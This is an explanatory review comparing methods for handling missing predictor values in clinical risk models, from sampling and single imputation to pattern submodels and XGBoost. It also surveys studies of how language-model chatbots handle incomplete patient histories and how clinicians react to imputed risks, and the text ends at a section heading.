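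| Predictions reported | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 882 | 86.2% |
| Entropy within the cut-off | 774 | 89.3% |
| Adjusted entropy within the cut-off | 756 | 90.0% |

Nearly all the gain came from ordinary entropy. The adjustment withheld 18 more predictions, of which about 11 were correct and seven wrong. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues call the improvement modest and attribute this partly to their data, in which only the spinal fluid measurements were often missing (in 70% of cases). The results are from validation data, and the method has no coverage guarantee.

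They also acknowledge that a model may already be less confident when inputs are missing, so the adjustment could count the same gap twice. It will do so if the averaged prediction is correct, because that prediction already allows for the missing test. They are right to want to separate hard cases from incomplete ones, but the spread of predictions across completions does this without changing the predicted risk.

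## Is sampling better than simpler ways of coping?

To use sampling, a hospital has to estimate the learned conditionals, store them with the risk model and run the model many times per patient. Storing one typical value per input is much less work. In *Prediction in the presence of missing values* (2025), Bart Mertens, a statistician at Leiden University Medical Center, argues that there is "no credible alternative" to averaging predictions over imputations. Other researchers find that a single estimate, a median, a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs or a model that accepts gaps does about as well as sampling and is easier to install.

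### How each method treats one patient

Of the 1,000 patients with the running example's known values, 800 had the blood test and 200 did not. Among those tested, 160 were positive, and 96 of them had the condition. The other 640 were negative, and 32 of them had it.

**Single regression imputation** predicts the missing value from the patient's known ones and enters that prediction without a random draw. Median and mean imputation are cruder versions that ignore the patient's known values. These 1,000 patients all have the same known values, so regression enters 0.2 for each untested one, and the logistic formula returns 9.3%. Developers can also enter 0.2 for the untested patients when they fit the formula. That raises the prediction to 11%, but they can adjust only a constant and one coefficient, so the formula can't match all three risks of 5%, 16% and 60%. Adding a missing indicator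 gives them a third number to adjust, which makes the match exact.

**Pattern submodels** are separate risk models, one per missingness pattern, each fitted only to patients with that pattern. For the untested patients here, the submodel predicts their observed rate, 32 in 200. A variant, the complete-case submodel, is fitted to everyone who has at least the required inputs and ignores their other data.

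**Models that accept missing values** don't need imputation. *Imputation for Prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2025) describes two. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees. When a tree splits on an input that is missing for a patient, the patient goes left, right or into a separate group, whichever gave the smallest error in training. SAINT, a neural network, learns a code for a missing value of each input. A tree that puts the untested patients in their own group predicts 16%, as the submodel does.

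The table also includes the case where doctors skip the test in patients who look well, so only 5% of the untested would test positive.

| Method | Untested by chance | Untested because they look well |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk | 16% | 7.75% |
| Enter 0.2, formula fitted to tested patients | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Enter 0.2 during development too | 11% | 8.9% |
| Enter 0.2 and add a missing indicator | 16% | 7.75% |
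| Pattern submodel, or a tree with a group for the untested | 16% | 7.75% |
| Complete-case submodel | 16% | 14% |
| Average over completions | 16% | 16% |

So several methods reach the right risk without learning the distribution of the missing inputs given the observed ones, and they stay right when the missingness is informative. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018) give the general argument for pattern submodels in *Missing data and prediction*. A model's expected error over all patients is the average of its errors within each missingness pattern, weighted by how common the pattern is. Using the best model for each pattern therefore gives the lowest overall error, whatever caused the values to be missing. They note that this argument does not apply to the C-statistic, which compares patients across patterns.

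But pattern submodels need more data. An estimate from 200 untested patients has a 95% interval of about 11 to 21%. Averaging over completions uses the 800 tested patients instead, which gives an interval of about 13 to 19%. The difference grows for rarer patterns, and a pattern that never occurred in the development data has no submodel. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume expect the loss of precision to be minor in many cases. They report that multiple imputation can match their submodels when values are missing at random, but takes more computing.

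A submodel also reports 16% without a spread. If only one yes-or-no test is missing, the hospital can recover the spread by combining two submodels. The model for tested patients gives a risk of 60% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one, so an overall risk of 7.75% among untested patients implies that 5% of them would test positive. This assumes that a given result means the same risk in tested and untested patients. The calculation doesn't work with several missing inputs, because many different distributions of results would give the same average risk.

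### The case for averaging predictions

Researchers who fit a model to each of several imputed datasets usually average the coefficients into one formula. *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome* (Mertens, Banzato and de Wreede, 2020) compared this with keeping all the fitted models and averaging each patient's predictions.

They studied 1,053 people with a pacemaker-like treatment for heart failure and 694 people with leukemia who had received a stem cell transplant. Half of the heart patients were missing an input, mostly because a measuring device had failed, and 35% of the leukemia patients were missing one. The team repeated each analysis ten times with new random draws and recorded how far each patient's predicted risk moved from that patient's average. The table shows the width, in percentage points, of the range containing the middle 80% of these movements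 for heart patients who were missing an input.

| Imputations | Averaged predictions | Averaged coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 6.5 |

With a single random draw, luck alone could move a patient's predicted risk by ten points or more. Mertens and colleagues consider the variation small enough for clinical use only with 1,000 imputations. The results for leukemia patients followed the same pattern. Yet the two methods had practically identical Brier scores, so comparing accuracy alone would have shown no difference between them.

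The advantage of averaging predictions is probably smaller than the table suggests. Averaging coefficients over 1,000 imputations removes almost all the random variation from the draws, so the remaining 6.5 points must come mainly from something else. Complete records, which need no imputation, show about the same variation (6.9 points). The likely cause is the cross-validation, which fits the model on nine tenths of the patients and tests it on the rest. The coefficient method divided the patients once per analysis, while the prediction method divided them again for every imputation and so averaged out the variation from the division too. A hospital that fits its final model once, on all its patients, would not have this variation.

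In the 2025 abstract, Mertens compares averaging against missing indicators, pattern submodels and models fitted to complete records. He reports that only averaging guarantees the required coverage, but that missing indicators and pattern submodels do much better on the Brier score and the C-statistic. He attributes this advantage to bias that these measures don't correct for. The abstract gives no figures.

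That explanation is hard to accept for the Brier score. The true probability gives the lowest expected score, so a method that scores better on new patients from the same population is, on average, closer to the risk given everything in the record, including which inputs are missing. The method is biased only if the aim is the risk given the known values alone. Catoire and colleagues trace much of the disagreement in this field to the difference between these two aims. In their simulations, pattern submodels came very close to the lowest achievable error in all five scenarios, while plain sampling did so in only some. However, the outcome was a number predicted by a linear formula, so the test could not show the error caused by filling in a single value when the model is logistic.

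Which aim to choose depends on whether clinicians will keep ordering tests the same way after deployment. Mertens's claim about coverage is a separate issue, and a better Brier score does not show whether it is true.

### What hospital software can run

The strongest practical argument against sampling is that it is hard to build into hospital record systems. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model due to missing risk factors*, worked with STRATIFY, a model with 13 inputs that identifies emergency patients with acute heart failure who can safely go home. More than 30% of such patients lacked at least one input when the doctor had to decide. Technical staff at several emergency departments told the team that even a sophisticated single imputation was very hard to add to their systems, and Sun and colleagues rule out sampling for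 the same reason.

Their alternative is a submodel for each pattern of missing inputs. A hospital can calculate these submodels without outcome data, using the published coefficients and a set of complete records from its own patients. The software regresses the missing inputs' contribution to the score on the known inputs, then adds the resulting corrections to the original coefficients. In simulations, the method performed about as well as imputation by chained equations with the random part removed.

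This similarity is expected because, algebraically, the corrected coefficients give the same score as predicting each missing input by linear regression and entering the prediction. The submodel is a regression fill worked out in advance, so it has the same weakness, and the patient with the missing test would get 9.3%. It differs from Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume's submodels, which are fitted to the outcomes of patients missing the same inputs.

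The main obstacle to sampling is probably that record systems accept a simple formula but not a program that draws random values. Computing power is a weak objection for a model with 13 inputs. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume call multiple imputation "not viable" in the clinic, but largely because it requires refitting, which a stored joint normal model avoids.

Summaries of the evidence differ somewhat on whether a single regression estimate is as good as several sampled values. Sun and colleagues describe two simulation studies as favoring the single estimate. In one of them, averaging over the missing inputs by sampling performed between the other approaches. The guide *Developing clinical prediction models* reports that, in the other, single imputation can do well but multiple imputation tends to be more consistent and stable.

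### Comparisons on patient data

Mean filling is the easiest method to beat. Nijman and colleagues compared heart patients' scores from filled-in records with their scores from complete ones, and found that a joint normal model did better than mean filling. The joint normal model had a mean squared error of 0.10, against 0.13 for mean filling. Its C-statistic was 0.70 against 0.68, and its calibration slope was 1.01 against 0.92.

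These gains depended on the patients used to estimate the imputation model. When the team estimated the joint normal model on a different group of patients, discrimination stayed about the same but calibration got worse, so they recommend updating the imputation model in each new setting. A hospital that checked only the C-statistic would miss the worse calibration, because the C-statistic measures only discrimination.

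Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models*, compared mean filling with two methods that use a patient's other values, a joint normal model and separate regressions. Those two methods had the lowest errors and helped most when several inputs were missing together, but for some single inputs they were hardly better than the mean. The results support using a patient's other values, which a single regression fill also does. The study didn't test whether random draws improve on that.

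A much larger study found no benefit from more complex methods. *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches* (Berkelmans, Read and colleagues, 2022) tested five methods for predicting cardiovascular disease in people with diabetes: two kinds of submodel, conditional imputation, the population median, and a method that used only published risk ratios and population statistics. The methods had a C-statistic of 0.82 on 419,533 patients in Sweden and 0.74 on 226,953 in Scotland. They differed only when the researchers deleted age, the most important input, at random.

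Cardiovascular models rely so heavily on age that a missing cholesterol value changes most people's predicted risk only a little. When all plausible values lead to nearly the same risk, filling in the median is good enough. Since clinics nearly always know a patient's age, this supports using the median in ordinary cardiovascular care. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a model in which one blood test can move the risk from 5% to 60%. A C-statistic for the whole population also hides errors in the few people whose missing value does matter.

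In intensive care, a still simpler method is to reuse the patient's last reading. Digitale and colleagues tested six ways of handling missing values on 300 datasets of children on ventilators, with artificial gaps in 10 to 36% of entries. The task was to predict whether a child could soon come off the ventilator. Carrying the last reading forward gave the smallest imputation errors and usually the best predictions, improving the outcome measures by 1.3% on average. It worked best for inputs that change slowly. The complete dataset behind the experiment had itself been filled in partly by interpolation and nearest readings, which favored this method, but the method was still among the best on values that staff had actually measured.

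Digitale and colleagues also tested averaging directly, by building 30 prediction models on 30 imputed datasets and averaging each child's predictions. Averaging gave the highest C-statistic at the two lower levels of missingness when they imputed with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and predicted with a model of the same general type as XGBoost. At the highest level, carrying the last reading forward gave the highest C-statistic. Letting the prediction model handle missing values itself gave almost the best balanced accuracy without extra computation.

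Averaging may have done well because it used several sampled imputations, or simply because it combined 30 models, which often works better than using one even when nothing is missing. The team cites earlier work that attributes multiple imputation's success to this second effect. They did not measure calibration, so the study gives little evidence about the accuracy of the predicted risks. They also gave extra weight to the rarer outcome during training, which changes the predicted probabilities.

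### Why better fills barely help flexible models

Le Morvan and Varoquaux measured how much filling in missing values more accurately improves the final prediction. They took 19 tables of numerical data, on subjects from house prices to aircraft control, and deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. They filled the gaps in four ways, including the mean and missForest, and trained three prediction models on the filled tables, with and without indicators of which values were missing. The experiment took about a million runs, across ten repeats and many settings.

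R², the share of variation explained, measured the accuracy of both the filled-in values and the predictions, with 1 meaning perfect estimates. The gain in prediction R² was usually a tenth or less of the gain in imputation R². For XGBoost it was about a fortieth, so raising imputation R² by 0.3, the typical difference between filling in the mean and the best fill when half the values were missing, raised prediction R² by only about 0.0075.

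Flexible models gain little from better fills because they can learn to treat filled-in values specially, as the tree did with the untested patients. The simplest network in the comparison gained more. Better fills also improved predictions more reliably when the outcome was an artificial linear function of the inputs. This matters in medicine because many deployed risk models are fixed logistic formulas, which cannot adapt to filled-in values.

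Adding missing indicators improved predictions even though the values were missing completely at random. In that case the indicators can't contain information about the outcome, but they mark which values the model can rely on. When the team shuffled the indicators so that they showed how many values were missing but not which, the benefit disappeared.

In another test, high values were more likely to be missing, and better fills helped even less. Without indicators, they sometimes made XGBoost and SAINT worse. Le Morvan and Varoquaux treat completely random gaps as the best case for imputation, which seems right for accuracy. But they tested only single fills and left random draws and multiple imputation to future work. Their result is a good reason not to put effort into more accurate fills for a flexible model, but it doesn't show whether sampling is worthwhile.

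### Building, testing and using a model with the same gaps

The study most relevant to deployment is *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025), which covers how the handling of missing data at different stages fits together. The team simulated 600 scenarios, each repeated 100 times with 100,000 patients for development and another 100,000 for validation. The models had two inputs, one always known and the other missing for 10, 20 or 50% of patients. The outcome affected 20% of patients. The team paired each of five reasons for missingness in development with each of the same five in validation, so the reason could change between stages.

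They built models using complete records only, mean filling, single regression, multiple imputation with and without the outcome, and pattern submodels. For each combination, they measured how far the model fell short of the true formula when both were used with the same inputs missing, and checked whether the validation result matched the performance in use.

For models that doctors will use only with complete records, the safest choice was multiple imputation that includes the outcome, in both development and validation. Even this failed when the chance of a value being missing depended on both the value itself and the outcome. For models that will accept records with gaps, the team recommends handling the gaps by the same method in development, validation and use. Models developed with a different method from the one applied in use were generally less well calibrated, whatever the reason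 for the gaps.

Published studies often validate a model with multiple imputation but deploy it with mean filling. The validation then estimates how well the model works for users with complete data, and it performs worse in the clinic. Tsvetanova and colleagues found that the error in estimated performance depended mainly on the imputation method used in validation, not the one used in development. Anyone testing an existing model should therefore fill the gaps the way the clinic will, even if the developers did something else. The team acknowledges that part of the finding is true by definition, because they measured performance in use on the validation patients.

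The team gives QRISK as an example of a mismatch between how a model is developed and how it is used. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits complete records, but the deployed calculator fills gaps with typical values. The team suggests two separate models, one for complete records and one for incomplete ones.

They repeated the comparison on 6,600 people who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, 204 of whom died within 90 days. The input most often missing, for 1,208 patients, was a measure of how well the lungs absorb gas. Single regression and multiple imputation generally gave similar validation results, while mean filling, complete records and pattern submodels gave quite different ones. This is a mild test because the registry had already removed any input with more than 20% of values missing. The lung measure was also missing about as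 often in those who died (20%) as in survivors (18%), so knowing that it was missing would help little in predicting death.

### Why the outcome belongs in one stage and not the other

Developers who draw missing values need to take the outcome into account, as the running example shows. Suppose they ignore it. Of the 200 untested patients, the software draws a positive test for 40 and a negative one for 160. The draw is unrelated to who has the condition, so 16% of each group has it. Adding these patients to the tested ones lowers the share with the condition among "positive" patients from 60% to 51% and raises it among "negative" ones from 5% to 7%.

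The formula is correct again if the draw depends on the outcome. Among tested patients, 75% of those with the condition were positive, as were 9.5% of those without it. At these rates, 24 of the 32 untested patients who have the condition get a positive draw, and so do 16 of the 168 who don't. Of the 40 patients with positive draws, 24 have the condition, which is the 60% the formula gives.

A single regression fill must not use the outcome. If it did, it would enter 0.75 for every untested patient with the condition and 0.095 for every one without it, and the model would learn to infer the outcome from the filled value. When the software is in use, it has to draw missing values without the outcome.

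| Development draws | Risk if tested positive | Risk if tested negative | Average for the untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the outcome | 51% | 7% | 16% |
| With the outcome | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| Correct risk | 60% | 5% | 16% |

If the software averages each patient's predictions, using the outcome to draw missing values in development but not in deployment gives correct predictions for everyone. Leaving the outcome out of the draws in both stages makes the predictions wrong for the 800 patients who had the test. Tsvetanova and colleagues, by contrast, found that when the deployed system drew values without the outcome, models developed the same way did best and the others had worse calibration.

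The disagreement probably comes from how the paper scored its predictions. It generated five imputed datasets and averaged the coefficients, but it does not describe averaging each patient's five predictions before scoring. If each filled-in dataset was scored separately, a patient with a random positive draw would count as having a 60% risk when the true figure is 16%. Across all 1,000 patients, only 51% of those given a 60% risk would have the outcome. This would make the correct formula look overconfident and the diluted one look perfectly calibrated.

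Their results fit this explanation. In validation, drawing values without using the outcome gave a different calibration slope from single regression, even when values were missing at random. In the scenario they illustrate, scoring one draw per patient would lower the slope to about 0.87 among patients with missing values. Averaging five draws would raise it to about 0.97, and averaging many would bring it close to 1.

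Their advice to handle missing inputs the same way at each stage is therefore well supported for fills and pattern submodels. For sampling, it may apply only to unaveraged draws, which clinics should not use.

### What the scores leave out

Almost all of these comparisons score one predicted risk per patient against the outcome. Berkelmans and colleagues used the C-statistic and calibration plots, Tsvetanova and colleagues added the Brier score, and Le Morvan and Varoquaux used R². None of these measures can detect a wrong spread of possible risks. A pattern submodel that gives the untested patients 16%, a sampler that gives them 16% with possible risks of 5% and 60%, and a faulty sampler that gives them 16% with possible risks of 15% and 17% all get identical scores.

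The second Nijman paper comes closer, because it checked whether the 95% intervals for the imputed inputs contained the true values. For both conditional methods, they did 95% of the time. But correct intervals for each input don't guarantee a correct spread for the risk. Suppose two missing inputs each give the score an SD of 0.5 and have a correlation of 0.75. Together they give it an SD of 0.94. Software that drew them independently would give 0.71, about a quarter too narrow, even though the interval for each input was correct.

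The Bern trial did score the whole set of possible risks, and there, with artificially hidden values, sampling came out ahead.

A hospital can combine methods, showing the risk from a pattern submodel or a model with missing indicators and using sampling to work out whether a test could change the decision. Comparing this risk with the one from sampling is also an easy way to check the draws, because a clear difference suggests that they don't describe the untested patients and that the spread is wrong too.

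## Do language models notice when a patient's history is incomplete?

Patients and doctors also describe incomplete cases to chatbots, which run on large language models. These models have no fixed list of inputs. They take in any text and write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the text so far. A history without a blood test therefore leaves no field empty, and the model processes it like any other text.

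When a test is missing from a patient's history, a chatbot's diagnosis still depends on some assumption about the result. Sampling software draws a value for the missing result, which a hospital can compare with its past patients' results. A chatbot goes straight from the history to a diagnosis, so there is no filled-in value to inspect.

Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, treats a language model as an imputer that fills in missing information implicitly when it answers. Repeated answers to the same question serve as the completed datasets. He applies the criterion from multiple imputation that these answers should vary more when more information is missing.

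The criterion holds on average but not for every patient. As an earlier section showed, a positive test would make the example patient's outcome less certain. Repeated answers also mix the uncertainty caused by a missing test with the uncertainty that remains when the record is complete. If a flawless model answered "yes" or "no" 100 times, it would answer "yes" about 16 times for her and about 16 times for a patient with a complete record and a risk of 16%, so the variation in its answers doesn't show which patient has a test missing.

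### A test on general questions

Van Buuren tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on general-knowledge questions about short passages of text, not on medical cases. Much stronger models now exist. He took 400 passages with one question each and gave the model the whole passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or none of it. At each level he collected ten answers of one to three words.

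He calculated two measures from the ten answers. Agreement, which he calls confidence, is the share that give the most common answer. Entropy measures how widely the answers are scattered:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here *p* is each distinct answer's share of the ten, and entropy is 0 if all ten are the same. If the ten split evenly between two answers, agreement is 0.5 and entropy is 0.69. If five are the same and the other five differ from those and from each other, agreement is still 0.5 but entropy is 1.50.

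In 148 questions, the model needed the passage to answer correctly. Without it, accuracy on these questions was only 0.05. Agreement fell from 1 but was still 0.52. Entropy followed the loss of accuracy more closely. However, van Buuren selected these questions partly because their entropy was almost zero with the full passage and high without it, so the selection produced some of this pattern, as he acknowledges. The fairer comparison uses all 400 questions. With half the passage, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy and agreement explained 19%, so entropy's advantage is real but modest.

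The results also depend on the sampling temperature, which Van Buuren set to 0.7. This makes likely words more likely and unlikely ones less likely. A flawless model that would answer "yes" for the example patient 16% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so only 8.6% of the time at 0.7, which is below her treatment threshold. All ten answers would be "no" 41% of the time, compared with 17% at a temperature of 1.

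### The same wrong answer every time

For 41 of the 400 questions (10%), the model was right with the full passage and gave the same wrong answer every time without it. One question asked what "AFC" stands for. The passage was about American football, where it means American Football Conference. Without the passage, the model always answered "Asian Football Confederation." Agreement was 1 and entropy was 0, so neither measure revealed the error.

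The measures give the same values when the model knows the answer. For another 54 questions, it gave the same correct answer every time without the passage, so unanimous answers were wrong for 41 of 95 questions (43%). *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used questions about common misconceptions, where entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with a C-statistic of only 0.58.

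When a patient's history is incomplete, a chatbot may fill the gap with the most likely value. If that assumption is wrong, asking 1,000 times instead of ten will not help, because all the answers share it. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia all fit, but a model may answer "flu" nearly every time because flu is so common in its training data. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) reports asking several models two diagnosis questions 500 times each. Ordinary setups erred both by repeating the same wrong diagnosis and by giving inconsistent answers, with up to 17 differently worded diagnoses for one question.

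### Diagnosis with findings withheld

The effect of a missing finding depends on its type. *MedClarify* (2026) hid one category of information at a time from written patient cases. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, tested whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy by showing models the same case with different sections missing. They drew ten answers for each version and counted the correct ones. To measure confidence, they asked the model whether it had enough information to answer and recorded the probability it gave to "answer now" over "seek more information".

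One case was a two-day-old boy who was vomiting bile and had not passed stool. He had Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells, and only a biopsy can confirm it. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

| Sections shown | Correct answers out of ten | Confidence | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 4 | 99% | 47% |
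| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

The untrained model was almost certain from the start. The last column shows the model after the team trained its confidence to match the share of correct answers for each version of a case. The trained model was still too confident with the history alone, but its confidence rose sharply only when the biopsy was added.

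Good overall calibration does not show that a model notices missing information. A model could be perfectly calibrated overall by giving every version of a case that case's average success rate, whether or not the biopsy is missing. Conformal intervals have the same weakness when their average coverage hides poor coverage for patients with incomplete histories.

The larger model Kimi K2.6 had the same problem on real emergency admissions with four possible abdominal diseases. The mean squared difference between its confidence and its success rate was 0.219. Rescaling the confidence lowered this to 0.124, and training lowered it to 0.105. Training also raised the C-statistic from 0.69 to 0.84, which rescaling can't do because it doesn't change which cases get the higher confidence.

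In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) took 1,050 published cases and showed a model each patient's findings one at a time, about 26 per case. After each finding, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other AI models had marked the point at which the findings ruled out every diagnosis but the right one, and the team kept only cases where all three agreed.

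Most of the nine models often answered too early, and extended reasoning made this worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered too early in 25% of cases without extended reasoning and in 97% with it, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Blocking early answers raised accuracy on the affected cases by 30 to 48 points, depending on the model. Shuffling the order of the early findings changed the outcome in 29 to 53% of cases, whereas a logistic risk model gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs.

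Claude Opus 4.8, which the team tested separately, answered too early in only 11% of cases but never answered in 60%, so its accuracy was 34%.

These results show that language models time their diagnoses poorly, but naming a diagnosis requires more certainty than deciding to treat. The example patient's doctor should treat her at a risk of 16%, long before the diagnosis is certain. Human reviewers also checked only some of the points at which the evidence became sufficient.

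### Do models ask for what is missing?

In 2024, they rarely did. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MediQ*, gave models a patient's age, sex and main complaint, and had a second program answer questions as the patient. Without an explicit option to ask, the models always answered at once. Given the option, they still asked nothing in most cases. The accuracies for GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions were:

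- 55.8% with the full case
- 45.6% with only the opening information
- 42.2% with the opening information and the option to ask
- 50.2% when a separate step first rated the model's confidence and made it ask if the rating was low

Letting the model ask questions lowered its accuracy, partly because it repeated questions and asked some that the record could not answer. Removing the repeated exchanges and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised accuracy by 5.7 points.

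A year later, models did much better when the prompt told them to investigate. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that began with two or three sentences about the patient. The model or doctor then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before naming a diagnosis. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at an average cost of $7,850. On the 56 most recent cases, 21 generalist physicians, who were not allowed to look anything up, diagnosed 19.9% correctly, at an average cost of $2,963.

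But o3 often stuck to its first idea and ordered reasonable tests rather than the ones most likely to settle the diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The Microsoft team also had o3 play a panel of five doctors, one of whom had to challenge the leading diagnosis. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Across all cases, one version of the panel was right 79.9% of the time, at about $2,400 per case.

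The exercise itself relies on imputation. When someone ordered a test that the published case did not mention, a language model that had access to the diagnosis made up a plausible result. Such results could point to the diagnosis more clearly than real ones, although physicians who reviewed 508 of the model's replies found none that gave away the diagnosis. None of the patients were healthy, so the study could not measure false alarms.

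Everyday health questions don't include an instruction to ask for missing information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On 181 questions that physicians considered low-risk but too vague to answer safely, the models answered without asking for more information in 73 to 96% of cases. On 180 vague questions with signs of danger, they failed to urge prompt care in 5 to 36% of cases. The models reacted to danger signs much more reliably than to missing information.

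Instructing the models to admit uncertainty lowered the rate of premature answers across all 861 questions by only four to eight percentage points. GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, judged the replies. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well.

### Stated confidence, agreement and entropy

A user can ask a chatbot how confident it is. The alternatives, agreement and entropy, are calculated from repeated answers. Van Buuren compared the wording of the answers, which would count "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different. Semantic entropy avoids this because it is calculated over meanings. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a version for diagnosis. The software draws several lists of possible diagnoses, groups the synonyms, calculates the entropy of the groups' shares and flags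 the case for review if the entropy is high.

Ren and colleagues compared 27 confidence measures while giving models 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each patient's information. The table shows the correlation between accuracy and three of the measures across these six levels. A value of 1 means accuracy and the measure rose together in a straight line.

| Model and measure | Simulated patients | Real doctor–patient dialogues | Exam cases |
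|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1, agreement | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1, stated confidence | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1, agreement | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1, entropy over meanings | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

Agreement did worst here too. Stated confidence did best, and *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot study of one medical model, also found that stated confidence fell when key information was missing. But a correlation ignores the level of confidence. If stated confidence rose from 90 to 95% in step with a rise in accuracy from 10 to 60%, the correlation would still be perfect. Stated confidence was also poor at separating right from wrong diagnoses on the exam cases, where measures based on repeated answers did best.

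The correlations also describe averages over about 200 patients. Li, Shung and Stadie compared the change in Kimi K2.6's stated confidence with the change in its success rate within individual cases as they added findings. The correlation was only 0.25 for the emergency cases and 0.37 for the exam cases. Stated confidence therefore reflects that short histories are harder on average, but is a weak guide to whether one patient's history lacks the decisive finding.

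Some tests of whether models notice missing information don't remove any. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, took 500 exam questions and added warnings that details might be missing. GPT-5's average stated confidence barely moved, from 81% to 80%, which they count as a failure. But the questions were otherwise unchanged and accuracy stayed at 82 to 84%, so steady confidence was correct.

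They also replaced the right answer with the option "insufficient information", which GPT-5 chose only 19% of the time. In a similar experiment by Handler and colleagues, models picked a wrong option in 53 to 82% of cases. A model that does this is too willing to answer, but in both experiments the patient's history was complete and only the right option was missing.

### Making the gaps visible

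Ren and colleagues' own method, MedConf, makes the model check the patient's history for missing information. The model proposes a diagnosis, the software retrieves medical texts about it, and the model uses these to list the typical symptoms and how important each one is. The model then marks each symptom as supported by, contradicted by or missing from the patient's account, and gives a confidence score based on the list. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, a diagnosis of appendicitis scored 30 out of 100 because important signs were missing. Ren and colleagues report that MedConf beat the existing methods with both models on all three datasets.

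Feng and colleagues check a proposed diagnosis with a second call to the model. In this call, the model must quote the findings that favor the diagnosis over its alternatives and name any missing information that could change the choice. The software submits the diagnosis only if the quotations match the record and no such information is missing. Together with a library of findings that distinguish similar diseases, this check raised Kimi K2.6's accuracy from 60% to 78% and cut its early answers from 50% to 20%. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, which had mostly waited too long to answer, rose from 34% to 85%.

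Neither method draws values for the missing findings, so neither estimates the probability that a test would change the diagnosis. The test-selection system by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues does propose such values, which makes the imputation explicit again, so it can be checked.

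## How do clinicians read a risk based on imputed values?

Research on imputation mostly measures how close the imputed values are to the true ones, but a risk calculated from them affects a patient only through the doctor who reads it. Haitjema, Nijman and colleagues (2024), in *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems*, asked doctors whether they would accept predictions based on imputed values. To their knowledge, no one had studied this before.

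### Seventeen clinicians and three patients

The team at University Medical Center Utrecht added a joint normal model to U-Prevent, a dashboard for cardiovascular risk. The dashboard calculated the SMART score, a ten-year risk for people who already have heart or vascular disease. European rules bar uncertified medical software from patient care, so the team wrote three cases using data from a Utrecht patient cohort. Each case had a risk of around 15%, the usual treatment threshold for this score.

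Seventeen clinicians from cardiology, vascular medicine and internal medicine took part, and 13 finished all nine questionnaires. They answered three per case, one before the software filled in the missing inputs, one after it did, and one after the team revealed the true values. For each missing input, the software entered the most likely value and showed a 95% interval around it. For yes-or-no inputs, it showed a probability.

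| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Blood pressure, C-reactive protein | C-reactive protein, three cholesterol values, years since first cardiovascular event | Blood pressure, diabetes, anti-clotting drugs |
| Found the imputed values realistic | 77–100% | 47–93% | 77–100% |
| Comfortable with the resulting risk | 67% | 29% | 18% |
| Found the difference from the true risk acceptable | 80% | 23% | 92% |
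| Comfortable after seeing the true values | 60% | 23% | 54% |
| Would use imputation in similar patients | 87% | 77% | 85% |
| Would use it to choose treatment | 18% | 8% | 15% |

The 18% comfort figure for case 3 comes from the article's text, but its table lists 15%. With so few respondents, each clinician accounts for six to eight percentage points.

Most clinicians found the values believable, except for the number of years since the first cardiovascular event. Fewer than half found that value realistic, though clinicians could get the true one by phoning the patient. They were less comfortable when they could see the intervals, except in case 3, where their comfort was already low. In written comments, they complained mainly that the intervals were too wide or included impossible values such as negative numbers. They would use imputed risks to learn, to inform the patient and to decide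 on further tests, but rarely to choose a treatment. Mühlemann and colleagues recommend similar uses for their own imputed risks, which they describe as first indications and not as a replacement for the full calculation.

### Would better imputation make doctors comfortable?

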